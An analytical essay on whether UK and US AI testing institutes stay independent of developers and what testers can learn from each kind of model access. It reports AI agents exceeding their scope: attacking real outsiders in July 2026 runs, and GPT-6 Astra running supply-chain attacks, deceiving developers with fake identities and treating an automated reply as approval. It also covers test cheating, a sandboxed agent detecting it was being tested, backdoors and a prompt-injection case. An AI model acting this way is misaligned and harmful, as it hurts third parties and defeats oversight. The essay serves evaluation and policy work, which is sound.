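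AISI has little of what Stigler's firms wanted, since it can't set prices or shut a competitor out of the market. But companies would like to benefit from its reputation, and it can influence which dangers ministers worry about. One sign of capture might be that AISI kept warning about open-weight models, whose developers it doesn't need, and said little about its partners' closed models. That pattern could also have an innocent explanation, since nobody can recall weights once they are published.

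Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought that scholars had become too quick to call agencies captured. Their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) defined capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly steering regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture must therefore say what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted. They must also show that the industry intended this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

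Nobody has publicly shown this about AISI or CAISI. The gradual process described above wouldn't count even if it happened that way, because a tester who softens a report unprompted is not responding to anything the industry did. In another chapter of the same volume, the legal scholar James Kwak described "cultural capture", in which officials come to see things as the industry does because they identify with its people, admire them or know them socially. This is closer to that gradual process. It fits a small field where testers and developers share an education, former employers and often friends, but it is even harder to prove.

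The case for independence should rest on a comparison with judges rather than an accusation of capture, because a judge with a conflict of interest is expected to step aside without proof of bias. Supporters of close cooperation can answer that another judge can take the case, whereas a government that removed AISI from a test of Anthropic's model would have no other body to replace it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

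In one aviation case, investigators did establish what went wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that aircraft are safe, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of every design, and Boeing's own employees know its aircraft best.

Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots should learn about the aircraft did not know this. Boeing also left the software out of the pilots' manuals. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

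A US House of Representatives committee investigation, published in September 2020, found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that some Boeing employees authorised to act for the agency had known of problems and not passed them on. It also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

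The FAA relied on Boeing, as AISI relies on developers, because the company has the product and the people who understand it. The company also knows about late changes that the government may not think to ask about. A developer can alter a model or its filters after testing ends, and the testers will learn of it only if somebody tells them. Both industries also work under commercial pressure to finish on time. Boeing, for example, was trying to catch up with a rival aircraft from Airbus.

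But AISI's own researchers, not Anthropic's staff, carry out its tests. Boeing's employees are more like the developers' staff who test their own companies' models for safety, and governments mostly don't interfere with that testing. AI also doesn't yet have standards comparable to the FAA's, which defined a safe aircraft in enough detail that investigators could identify where Boeing and the agency had departed from them.

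The 737 MAX case suggests that legal powers are not enough to secure independence. The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, and it did eventually ground it, but for years those powers did not make it independent of Boeing. The case also offers some support for cooperation, since the FAA's engineers would have benefited from a closer look at the software, which they could have had without letting Boeing's employees do the checking. It is therefore much stronger evidence against handing judgement to a company than against working with its engineers.

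### Telling capture from cooperation

Supporters of close cooperation reply that working closely with developers isn't evidence of being influenced by them, and they point to AISI's record. By April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models from leading companies and suggested ways to reduce the risks it found, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute "highly effective" and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but warn that the way it works depends on the companies' goodwill.

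The record is impressive, but it is weak evidence of independence. Developers want to know about holes in their safeguards, so even a captured institute would keep finding them. Findings that cost a company money, such as advice to postpone a launch, would be better evidence. The Fable 5 episode may be an example, since AISI's unwelcome findings didn't stay secret and the peer could describe them in Parliament.

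AISI can also be blunt. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the institute believed, without being certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But the warning wasn't about a particular company, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says Burnham had drawn on conversations with the heads of AI developers as well as with AISI, so the warning doesn't show how AISI behaves when it disagrees with a particular partner.

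Comparing drafts with published reports would be more informative. If developers' comments lead only to corrections of fact and the removal of real secrets, AISI is cooperating. If criticism regularly gets weaker after a company reads it, and no factual error explains the change, something is wrong. A parliamentary committee or an auditor could make the comparison in private. Either could also check whether AISI drops projects that its partners dislike, and whether its reports on a company become gentler after that company refuses it access to a model.

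Another test is whether CAISI treats similar weaknesses alike, whoever made the model. It has assessed Chinese open-weight models that it could download without anyone's help. If it described their faults in detail but kept quiet about the same faults in its partners' models, that would look bad, but it would not prove that the partners were responsible. The Associated Press has described informal reporting to the White House, so the pressure could equally have come from politicians.

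Parliament has struggled to get enough access to check any of this. On 7 September 2026, Byrne's committee, then the Business and Trade Committee (2026), complained to AISI's director that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The delay may only mean that the office was busy over the summer. An earlier Commons committee made a more useful request in 2024, asking the institute to disclose which models it had tested before release, a summary of the results, and whether it had requested changes to improve safety, as recorded in Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. With that information and a record of what each company did in response, outsiders could begin to see whether AISI asks less of the developers it depends on most.

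## The case for choosing work that does not need developers

A testing body can also reduce its dependence on developers by choosing work that doesn't need them. Many AI safety questions don't involve unreleased models. For example, AISI could study how criminals use models already on sale, or whether a hospital's computers could withstand an AI-assisted attack. If it spent more time on such questions, it would lose less when a company refused it a model, and it would have less reason to go easy on that company. This needs no new law, and AISI could still test closed models whenever developers offered them.

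Another argument is that these bodies are small. CAISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. If its staff repeat tests that a developer has already run well, they aren't doing the work that only a government can do.

### Comparative advantage

The economic idea behind this is comparative advantage. An organisation has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other work to do it than others would, even if it is slower at the task.

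Suppose a developer's safety team needs one week to test a model and two weeks to analyse a threat, such as a criminal gang using AI for fraud. A government institute needs four weeks for a test and three for an analysis, so it is slower at both. But an analysis takes the developer as long as two tests, while it takes the institute only as long as three-quarters of a test. The institute therefore has the comparative advantage in threat analysis.

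Suppose each team has 24 weeks:

| How the teams spend their time | Developer's tests | Institute's tests | Threat analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each team gives 12 weeks to each task | 12 | 3 | 10 |
| The institute only analyses threats; the developer gives 4 weeks to threats and 20 to tests | 20 | 0 | 10 |

Specialising produces the same number of analyses and five more tests, and nobody works any longer.

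However, the example treats a developer's test of its own model as equal to the institute's test, which critics of AISI's dependence would reject. Specialising adds eight developer tests and loses three independent ones, so it does more harm than good if one independent test is worth more than about 2.7 developer tests. Independence probably adds little to a routine set of exam questions, but an independent test could easily be worth more than 2.7 developer tests when the claim is that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon.

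Private testers could supply some of the missing independence. But according to MeriTalk, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who wants compulsory government reviews of powerful models, said in November 2026 that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The argument also assumes that the developer will run the tests the institute gives up, and a developer in a hurry might not.

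### Threats and infrastructure

Secret knowledge of threats is the clearest example of something a government has and a developer lacks. An intelligence agency may know that a group tried to make a weapon and where it got stuck, and testers can use this to work out what kind of help from a model would matter. When the British government gave AISI its present name in February 2025, it said the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the wider national security community. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI, including its use to make child sexual abuse images, according to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

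Developers can see what people ask their models to do, so they may notice a new kind of fraud before the police do. A government that did not work closely with them would lack that information, although it could still learn a lot from victims, arrests and its own agencies.

Protecting critical infrastructure is even more clearly the state's job, because an AI company can't reorganise a water company's computer systems. The need is becoming more urgent. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told MPs there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The NCSC has said Britain should be ready for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls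 for global action*.

Most of this work belongs to security agencies rather than testing bodies. MeriTalk reported that US Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for 2027, including at least $5 million for AI-enabled security testing. The total is more than 250 times CAISI's annual budget. A testing body can contribute by telling these agencies what kinds of attack to expect and how AI might help them defend themselves, as AISI has done with the NCSC. Even then, the defenders may want the best closed models, so the government would still need developers as suppliers.

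### Testing open-weight models

Open-weight models suit this strategy well because testers can run them without permission and have white-box access, which allows research that a closed model's developer might not permit. In October 2026 AISI published a study of whether open-weight models that work with proteins are safer when dangerous material is kept out of their training data. AISI found that they are, but that further training by a user might undo the benefit.

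*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, was AISI's first public measurement of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber ability. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to ones that call for ten years' experience in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

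The researchers also used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. They estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks, and they lack the active defenders a real attacker might face.

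The combined results indicate a gap of four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months AISI had measured for open-weight models from most of 2025. The researchers made no special effort to bring out the open models' full ability, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

AISI ran Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models without using either company's own services. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, and the researchers got past these refusals by retrying a few times. This is about as little developer help as a model evaluation can involve, at least for open-weight models.

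CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself, on chips in the cloud, for an evaluation it published in May 2026. It used nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the set in advance so that it couldn't pick benchmarks that made the model look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

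DeepSeek's own figures suggested that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as American models from two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a well-known set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78% respectively. A public body can add this kind of evidence, since a developer can't tune its model to a test it has never seen and has little reason to advertise a poor result.

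CAISI combined the scores with a method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students and questions at the same time. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI found the capabilities and difficulties that best fitted the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight, and compared DeepSeek's capability with the trend among American models.

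A figure like "eight months behind" therefore depends on the choice of tests. AISI's five-month estimate for the same model covered only cybersecurity, while CAISI's eight-month estimate covered five fields. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average gap in general capability at four months in the first part of 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch researcher Alexander Barry, gives a larger figure for the newer GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that by late November the gap seemed to be widening, perhaps to nine months, as Chinese developers found it harder to get advanced chips and to learn from American models' outputs.

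The two governments' joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, depended more on developers. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser, it never managed to run arbitrary code, whereas the best American models did so on an average of 20.

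For this comparison, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran the American closed models with their system-level safeguards disabled. The public versions have those safeguards switched on, so the developers presumably helped. A government can measure an open-weight model by itself, but it may still need the cooperation of closed-model developers to tell how far the open-weight model lags behind theirs.

Kimi K3 wasn't fully open at the time either. The team published its results on 23 July, a week after the model's launch, and Moonshot had promised the weights by 27 July. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the team could run.

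Groups outside government can also do this work. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 and found it refused none of the offensive cyber or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If Epoch AI and SaferAI can run good public tests, AISI's advantage lies in the tests it can't publish, including those that draw on secret knowledge. CAISI's findings about Chinese models also need some outside checking, because its job includes defending American industry as well as measuring that industry's rivals.

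### Studying how AI affects people

The difficult part of research on how AI affects people is often recruiting participants. In December 2025, AISI and several universities published a study in *Science* of how chatbots change political opinions. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* reports that they tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues, with over 76,000 participants.

The University of Oxford (2025) reported that model size was not the main influence on how persuasive a model was. After further training, very small, widely available models could become as persuasive as huge proprietary ones. This result strongly favours choosing work that doesn't need developers, because a government could study the danger with a small model instead of waiting for a company to share its newest one.

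In June 2026, researchers from AISI, Oxford and elsewhere reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. In his newsletter *Import AI 462* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes their conclusion that training the humans didn't appear to close the gap.

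Such an experiment mainly tests whether a conversation changes what somebody believes or does. The researchers need a model that can hold a conversation, and many are already public. They don't need to examine its internals or have access before release. A newer model might be even more persuasive, but a result about the models people already use is still useful.

Developers do have one useful thing, the record of what people say to their chatbots. Experiments show what AI can do to people who agree to take part, but not how often chatbots change people's minds in ordinary life. Universities can run these experiments too, so the case for AISI doing them rests more on money and links to government than on any special skill. In February 2026, for example, AISI published a pilot study of how much AI speeds up common tasks at work, which it ran alongside the government's Future of Work Unit.

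### Standards and verification

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to do more work besides testing models before release, partly because they think it can no longer count on getting access to models that early. One of their proposals is to put AISI at the centre of a British AI assurance industry, made up of firms that check whether AI systems work as their makers claim. AISI would help these firms become trusted suppliers, and its free testing software, Inspect, could become the industry's standard tool. Using Inspect would save new firms the cost of building their own software.

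Inspect is already used outside Britain. CAISI used one of its agents to test DeepSeek V4 Pro on multi-step tasks. A developer could also write good testing software, but its rivals might suspect that the tests favoured its own models. AISI is less open to that suspicion because it has no model to sell.

Under the same proposal, AISI would help set requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify the firms that met them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain will sometimes need domestic testers for this work. They accept that ministers would have to widen AISI's remit to give it this role, since it is currently a research body.

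They also see an economic opportunity in AI assurance. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* estimates that the British industry, worth about £1 billion in 2024, could be worth £18.8 billion by 2035, but only if the obstacles to wider use of AI are dealt with. They write that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, which is too early.

AISI can publish standards without anyone's permission, but it can't make companies follow them. CEPA, an American think tank, makes this point in an otherwise admiring account of the institute's methods. The government plans for AISI to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and 10 Downing Street has asked AI companies to work with AISI on them. Developers will therefore be involved early, but they will advise on a public document rather than decide whether the work can happen.

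Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to work with ARIA to plan research on verification, meaning ways to check whether companies or countries are keeping an agreement, such as a limit on how fast they develop new models. They suggest work on identifying AI agents and tracing their actions, too. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton argues that verification tools could help control the pace of AI development and that Britain could build an industry around them.

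A government's advantage in verification is as much political as technical. Anthropic would be unlikely to let OpenAI inspect its data centres, and the United States and China would be even warier of each other. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither superpower. China might doubt that, given AISI's close work with American companies and agencies. A little more independence from them could therefore make AISI more useful for verification.

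Researchers can develop verification methods on ordinary computers, without a frontier developer's help. But using those methods requires the data centre's owner to let in inspectors or their equipment.

All this could easily be too much for one small institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. For example, they say AISI should avoid becoming a research funder. But AISI already funds research. It reports that by February 2026 its Alignment Project had £27 million in total funding and had chosen 60 projects. If AISI seriously tried to follow its comparative advantage, it would have to give up some work as well as add more.

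### Late results and early warning

The main objection to relying on open-weight models is that testing them reveals new abilities too late. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen. If open models had stayed four to seven months behind closed ones, a government that tested only open models would have found similar abilities between August and November, when criminals could already have downloaded the model it was testing. AISI says it can't predict from its results whether open models will repeat those jumps.

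Secret knowledge doesn't solve this problem, since an intelligence agency needs access to a closed model to test it, even if the test is classified. The agency can prepare by trying its test on an open-weight model first. That would save time once it got access to a closed model, but the results would be weak evidence of what the closed model could do.

One argument for work that does not need developers is that a government needs to know what AI criminals can get hold of, as well as what the best model can do. An attacker with a six-month-old model can still do a lot of damage. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. A government that knows this can press software makers to deliver updates faster, which is useful whatever the newest closed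 model can do.

AISI makes a related argument about "preparation time". When a closed model acquires a dangerous ability, defenders have a few months to repair their systems before an open-weight model acquires it too and anyone can use it without the developer's safeguards.

This is a good argument for measuring the gap, but an institute that tests only open-weight models learns about a new ability on the day that attackers get it. To have months of warning, it must find out what closed models can do soon after they appear.

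This work may not need the model before release, though. About four months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, GLM-5.2 matched it on AISI's short tasks. A tester who started using Opus 4.6 as an ordinary customer on launch day would have had nearly all of those four months. Early access would have added some time, but under Trump's executive order of June 2026, the government could get up to 30 days of access before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk. Access on release day would therefore provide most of the benefit of early access for this work.

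The safeguards on a customer's version may hide the ability that testers want to measure, and a developer can limit its most capable model to a few chosen customers. AISI's argument is also about defenders who have access to the best closed models, so a government that gets the warning without access to those models may struggle to respond.

Choosing other work could improve AISI's position when it does test closed models. If a developer offered a model ten days before launch and wanted a say in the wording of the report, an institute with little else to do would probably accept. One busy with open-weight models, persuasion experiments and the security of hospitals could refuse the terms, test the public version after launch, and explain in its report what it couldn't test on that version.

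## What testers can learn only with a developer's help

The most modest argument for cooperation is that testers need things only developers have. AISI and CAISI have published enough results to check this by comparing what they found with what a tester who bought the product after launch would have found. The claim is mostly right for dangerous capabilities, though access to a version of the model without safeguards has often mattered more than early access. It is weaker for security holes in finished products, which outsiders sometimes find.

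### What each kind of access can show

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts what outside evaluators might get into three categories: access to the model, information about it, and time. The table below is based mostly on this paper but splits access to the model into smaller steps.

| What the tester gets | What it can show | What it can't show |
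|---|---|---|
| The public interface | What customers can get the product to do, and whether its safeguards stop known attacks | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
| The same interface before release | The same things, while the developer can still fix them | The same gap, plus any changes the developer makes before launch |
| A safeguards-off version | How much the model could help an attacker | Whether the safeguards work, or whether the model is holding back |
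| Visible reasoning | Whether a failure was a refusal or a real limit, and whether the model suspected a test | Whether the written reasoning matches what produced the answer |
| Further training | Abilities that prompts don't bring out, and whether a customer's own training would undo the safeguards | Why the model behaves as it does |
| The weights | Signs of hidden behaviour inside the model, such as backdoors | What the developer found in its own tests |
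| Information on training | What dangerous material the model learned from, and what the developer's tests found | What the model will do in practice |

Testers need more than one kind of access to check most safety claims. Suppose a company says that its model can't help anyone make a nerve agent, and that its filters would stop the model from helping even if it could. Testers need a version without safeguards to check the first claim and the ordinary product to check the second.

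Charnock and colleagues count a version of the model without safeguards and visible reasoning as black-box access, though customers of a closed model don't normally get either. RUSI puts the raw reasoning one level deeper, under grey-box access. A tester with "black-box access" may therefore have much more access than a customer, or the same access.

One kind of access often can't make up for the lack of another. A backdoor, for example, might make a model write sabotaged code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. Testers who can only send prompts would have to find the phrase by chance. Charnock and colleagues think such flaws would be very hard to find from the outside, even with the full training data, and easier to find by looking inside the model. The evidence comes from open models, because no outside evaluator seemed to have tested a closed one with full white-box access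 by January 2026.

Information about a model can also be hard to verify. OpenAI once assured METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. The assurance was useful, but it came from the company METR was evaluating.

### How tests can miss a capability

A model may refuse a question that it could have answered. Suppose it gets 60 out of 100 biology questions right, gets 25 wrong and refuses 15. Its score is 60%, but it might have been able to answer as many as 75 correctly. Refusals can also be hard to count, because developers train some models to give a safe, incomplete answer, which looks much like an answer from a model that can't do better.

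OpenAI's own staff face this problem. The company's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, says they use probes to identify refusals and count each one as a success. In this field a probe usually reads a model's internal activity, which customers can't see. Counting refusals this way gives a cautious upper limit, and the post's author suspects that it accounts for most of the few big rises in Astra's biology scores. A version with safeguards off removes much of the guesswork because testers can see whether the model gets the answer right.

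Filters create a similar problem, because if a separate program blocks a request before it reaches the model, the tester has measured the filter rather than the model. Customers also face limits on how much they can use a model, so they may not be able to repeat a test often enough to trust the result.

A model that doesn't refuse a task may still fail it because it needed better tools or more time. Testers who don't try hard enough to draw out a model's abilities therefore usually make it look safer than it is. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing an agent could use changed both its measured ability and how fast frontier models seemed to be improving. Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is, since AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Someone has to read what the model did before trusting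 either a pass or a fail.

A serious cyber test can take a lot of work to build. AISI spent five months building its newest one, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with help from the American security firm SpecterOps. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted route for the attacker. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

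The models ran without safeguards, starting with a network connection but no login details, and had to take administrative control of the research division's Windows systems. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

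GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026)). The fastest run cost about $50, or roughly 22 million tokens at the same price per token. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would probably have recorded 12 failures and reported that the network was safe from this model.

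The result has important limits. The network had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder, AISI had turned off one of Windows' main defences for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it measured.

A tester with only the public product would have learned much less, even though GPT-6 Astra had been out for nearly three months when AISI published these results on 1 December. The public versions have guardrails against cyberattacks, so a customer who built the same network would mostly have been testing the guardrails. To measure the cyberattack ability itself, that customer might have had to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. If open-weight models still lag by the four to seven months that AISI measured in July, one would catch up between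 January and April 2027.

If a government wants to know how bad a guardrail failure would be, it has to test the capabilities that the guardrails block. Critics could reply that the public version is the one that matters, because criminals face the same guardrails. But guardrails fail, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, records that the institute had found weaknesses in every system it tested.

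### The safeguard tests of 2025

The joint work on safeguards in 2025 is a better example for the critics. That July, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's experts got early access to the product and used the time to learn how its parts fit together. They then attacked the version OpenAI had released to the public.

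CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites the user had logged in to. CAISI's staff first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, but after further work they developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI says the joint work included rapid feedback to resolve vulnerabilities and led to stronger safeguards.

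CAISI was attacking the released product, so a skilled outsider could have found the same flaws. RUSI describes a similar case from early 2025, in which researchers at Aim Security Labs discovered that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365's Copilot assistant leak private data. Early access to ChatGPT Agent presumably saved CAISI some time, but OpenAI doesn't say how much. CAISI contributed its skill, and OpenAI was ready to listen when CAISI contacted it.

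The work on filters depended more on the developers. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, along with details of how they were built, their known weaknesses, the content rules behind them and the scores they assigned. A customer learns only whether a message got through, but testers who have the scores can tell whether a filter stopped a dangerous request easily or only barely. The developer can then strengthen a weak filter before anybody gets past it.

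Customers would still have found some of these weaknesses, but more slowly, and criminals would have had the same chance to find them. Testing several versions is even harder from outside, because the public gets only the version the developer ships.

Safeguards have improved since the institutes began this work. AISI's trends report compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, an expert needed 40 times as much effort to get past the stronger model's safeguards. Over several generations of models, the time AISI's staff needed to find a method that worked across many requests rose from minutes to several hours, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The joint testing may have contributed, but developers also do their own testing and have their own reasons to improve safeguards, so the figures can't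 show how much of the improvement is due to AISI.

AISI has since moved on to systems that customers never use. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking frontier companies' internal monitors, which watch for bad behaviour by AI working inside those companies. A tester with access only to the public product could not do this, however skilled.

### The July 2026 runs

On 25 July 2026, AISI began what it considered a routine cyber test. OpenAI (2026) gives most of the details. AISI told AI agents to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve hidden text. The instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits.

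To get closer to a real attack, AISI gave the agents live internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and ran the models without their developers' cyber filters. It didn't tell the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet, and later named this as a possible contributing cause.

Some of the agents left the simulation and acted against outsiders. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, and another company's model, which Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) identified as Anthropic's Mythos 5, took the rest. In one of its two actions, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that the other company's agent had left exposed on the internet. In the other, it made a server carrying attack code reachable from the public internet. The attempt failed, and OpenAI says there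 is no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

AISI described the agents' behaviour overall as "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began. Staff stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, and both organisations disclosed the incident publicly the next day. In October AISI published a further study of why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software to reach the people who use it.

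Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had let the agents onto the open internet. Since the filters were also off, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. He has a point, and the episode is partly evidence about AISI's precautions. But AISI's instructions named the targets, and the agents went well beyond them.

A tester using the public versions would probably have seen little of this, because the cyber filters are meant to stop such work. The runs didn't require access to the models before launch, so the useful help from the developers was again the removal of safeguards. But outsiders could have learned that agents could behave this way before AISI reported it, because the attack on Hugging Face had already become public in July.

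AISI contributed a record of what the agents had done, under conditions that it had set and could study afterwards. But readers can infer little from the count of 19 about how common the behaviour is, because OpenAI's account doesn't include the number of runs. Measuring the rate requires a controlled experiment, and AISI ran one on OpenAI's next model.

### GPT-6 Astra before release

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September 2026, this time entirely inside a simulation. The model's cyber filters were off again. AISI gave it a security task and recorded whether it attacked software outside the task's scope.

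GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

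The model often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Testers who saw only the model's actions would have missed that reasoning. Clearer instructions may help a model that misunderstands them, but they may not stop one that recognises an empty approval and goes ahead anyway.

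The percentages also show why testers need enough runs. If a model does something with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With ten runs, a tester would catch the behaviour in GPT-6 Astra about 97% of the time but miss it in GPT-5.6 Sol about half the time. A tester who missed it might easily have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol never did this and that the behaviour was new in GPT-6 Astra.

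AISI's main worry about its result was that the model might have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The worry is realistic, since AISI reported in April 2026 that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name despite attempts to hide it. Reading a model's reasoning can reveal some suspicions that it is in a simulation, but a model can presumably also act on a suspicion without writing it down.

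OpenAI's own tests, described in the system card, suggested otherwise. They found GPT-6 Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI also reported that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Both sets of results could be correct, since a model may behave better across thousands of coding jobs and worse in a security exercise with the filters off. But readers who saw only OpenAI's tests would have got a much more reassuring picture.

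This is the best example so far of combining independent testing with a developer's help. OpenAI had to give AISI a model with its filters off, and readers needed someone other than OpenAI to choose the test.

A tester with the public product could have started only after launch, and OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. The tester might have found traces of it in tasks that the filters allow, or nothing until something went wrong in the real world. Instead, news of the attacks came out around the time of the launch. Gooding covered them in her report on the release, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, and AISI published its own account on 28 September.

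The early warning didn't stop the release, and AISI's advice was mostly about containment. AISI said that sandboxing and monitoring might be needed in addition to OpenAI's safeguards, and that both could become less reliable as models improve. It also found that past incidents were a useful guide to what to test for, though they can't help with a kind of failure that no earlier model has shown.

### How much access testers get

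AISI was probably better supplied for its work on GPT-6 Astra than most outside testers are. Charnock and colleagues looked at public reports and found that evaluators often had limited access, little information and only days to work. Apollo Research and AISI, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks, and no company appeared to have given more than that.

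With three weeks or less, evaluators can find obvious problems but usually can't design a new test or repeat one that went wrong. In Zero Energy, AISI discovers a configuration error and has to repair the network and run the models again, and GPT-6 Astra's median run alone took 42.6 hours. A team with five days would probably have to publish the flawed result with a caveat.

Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access:

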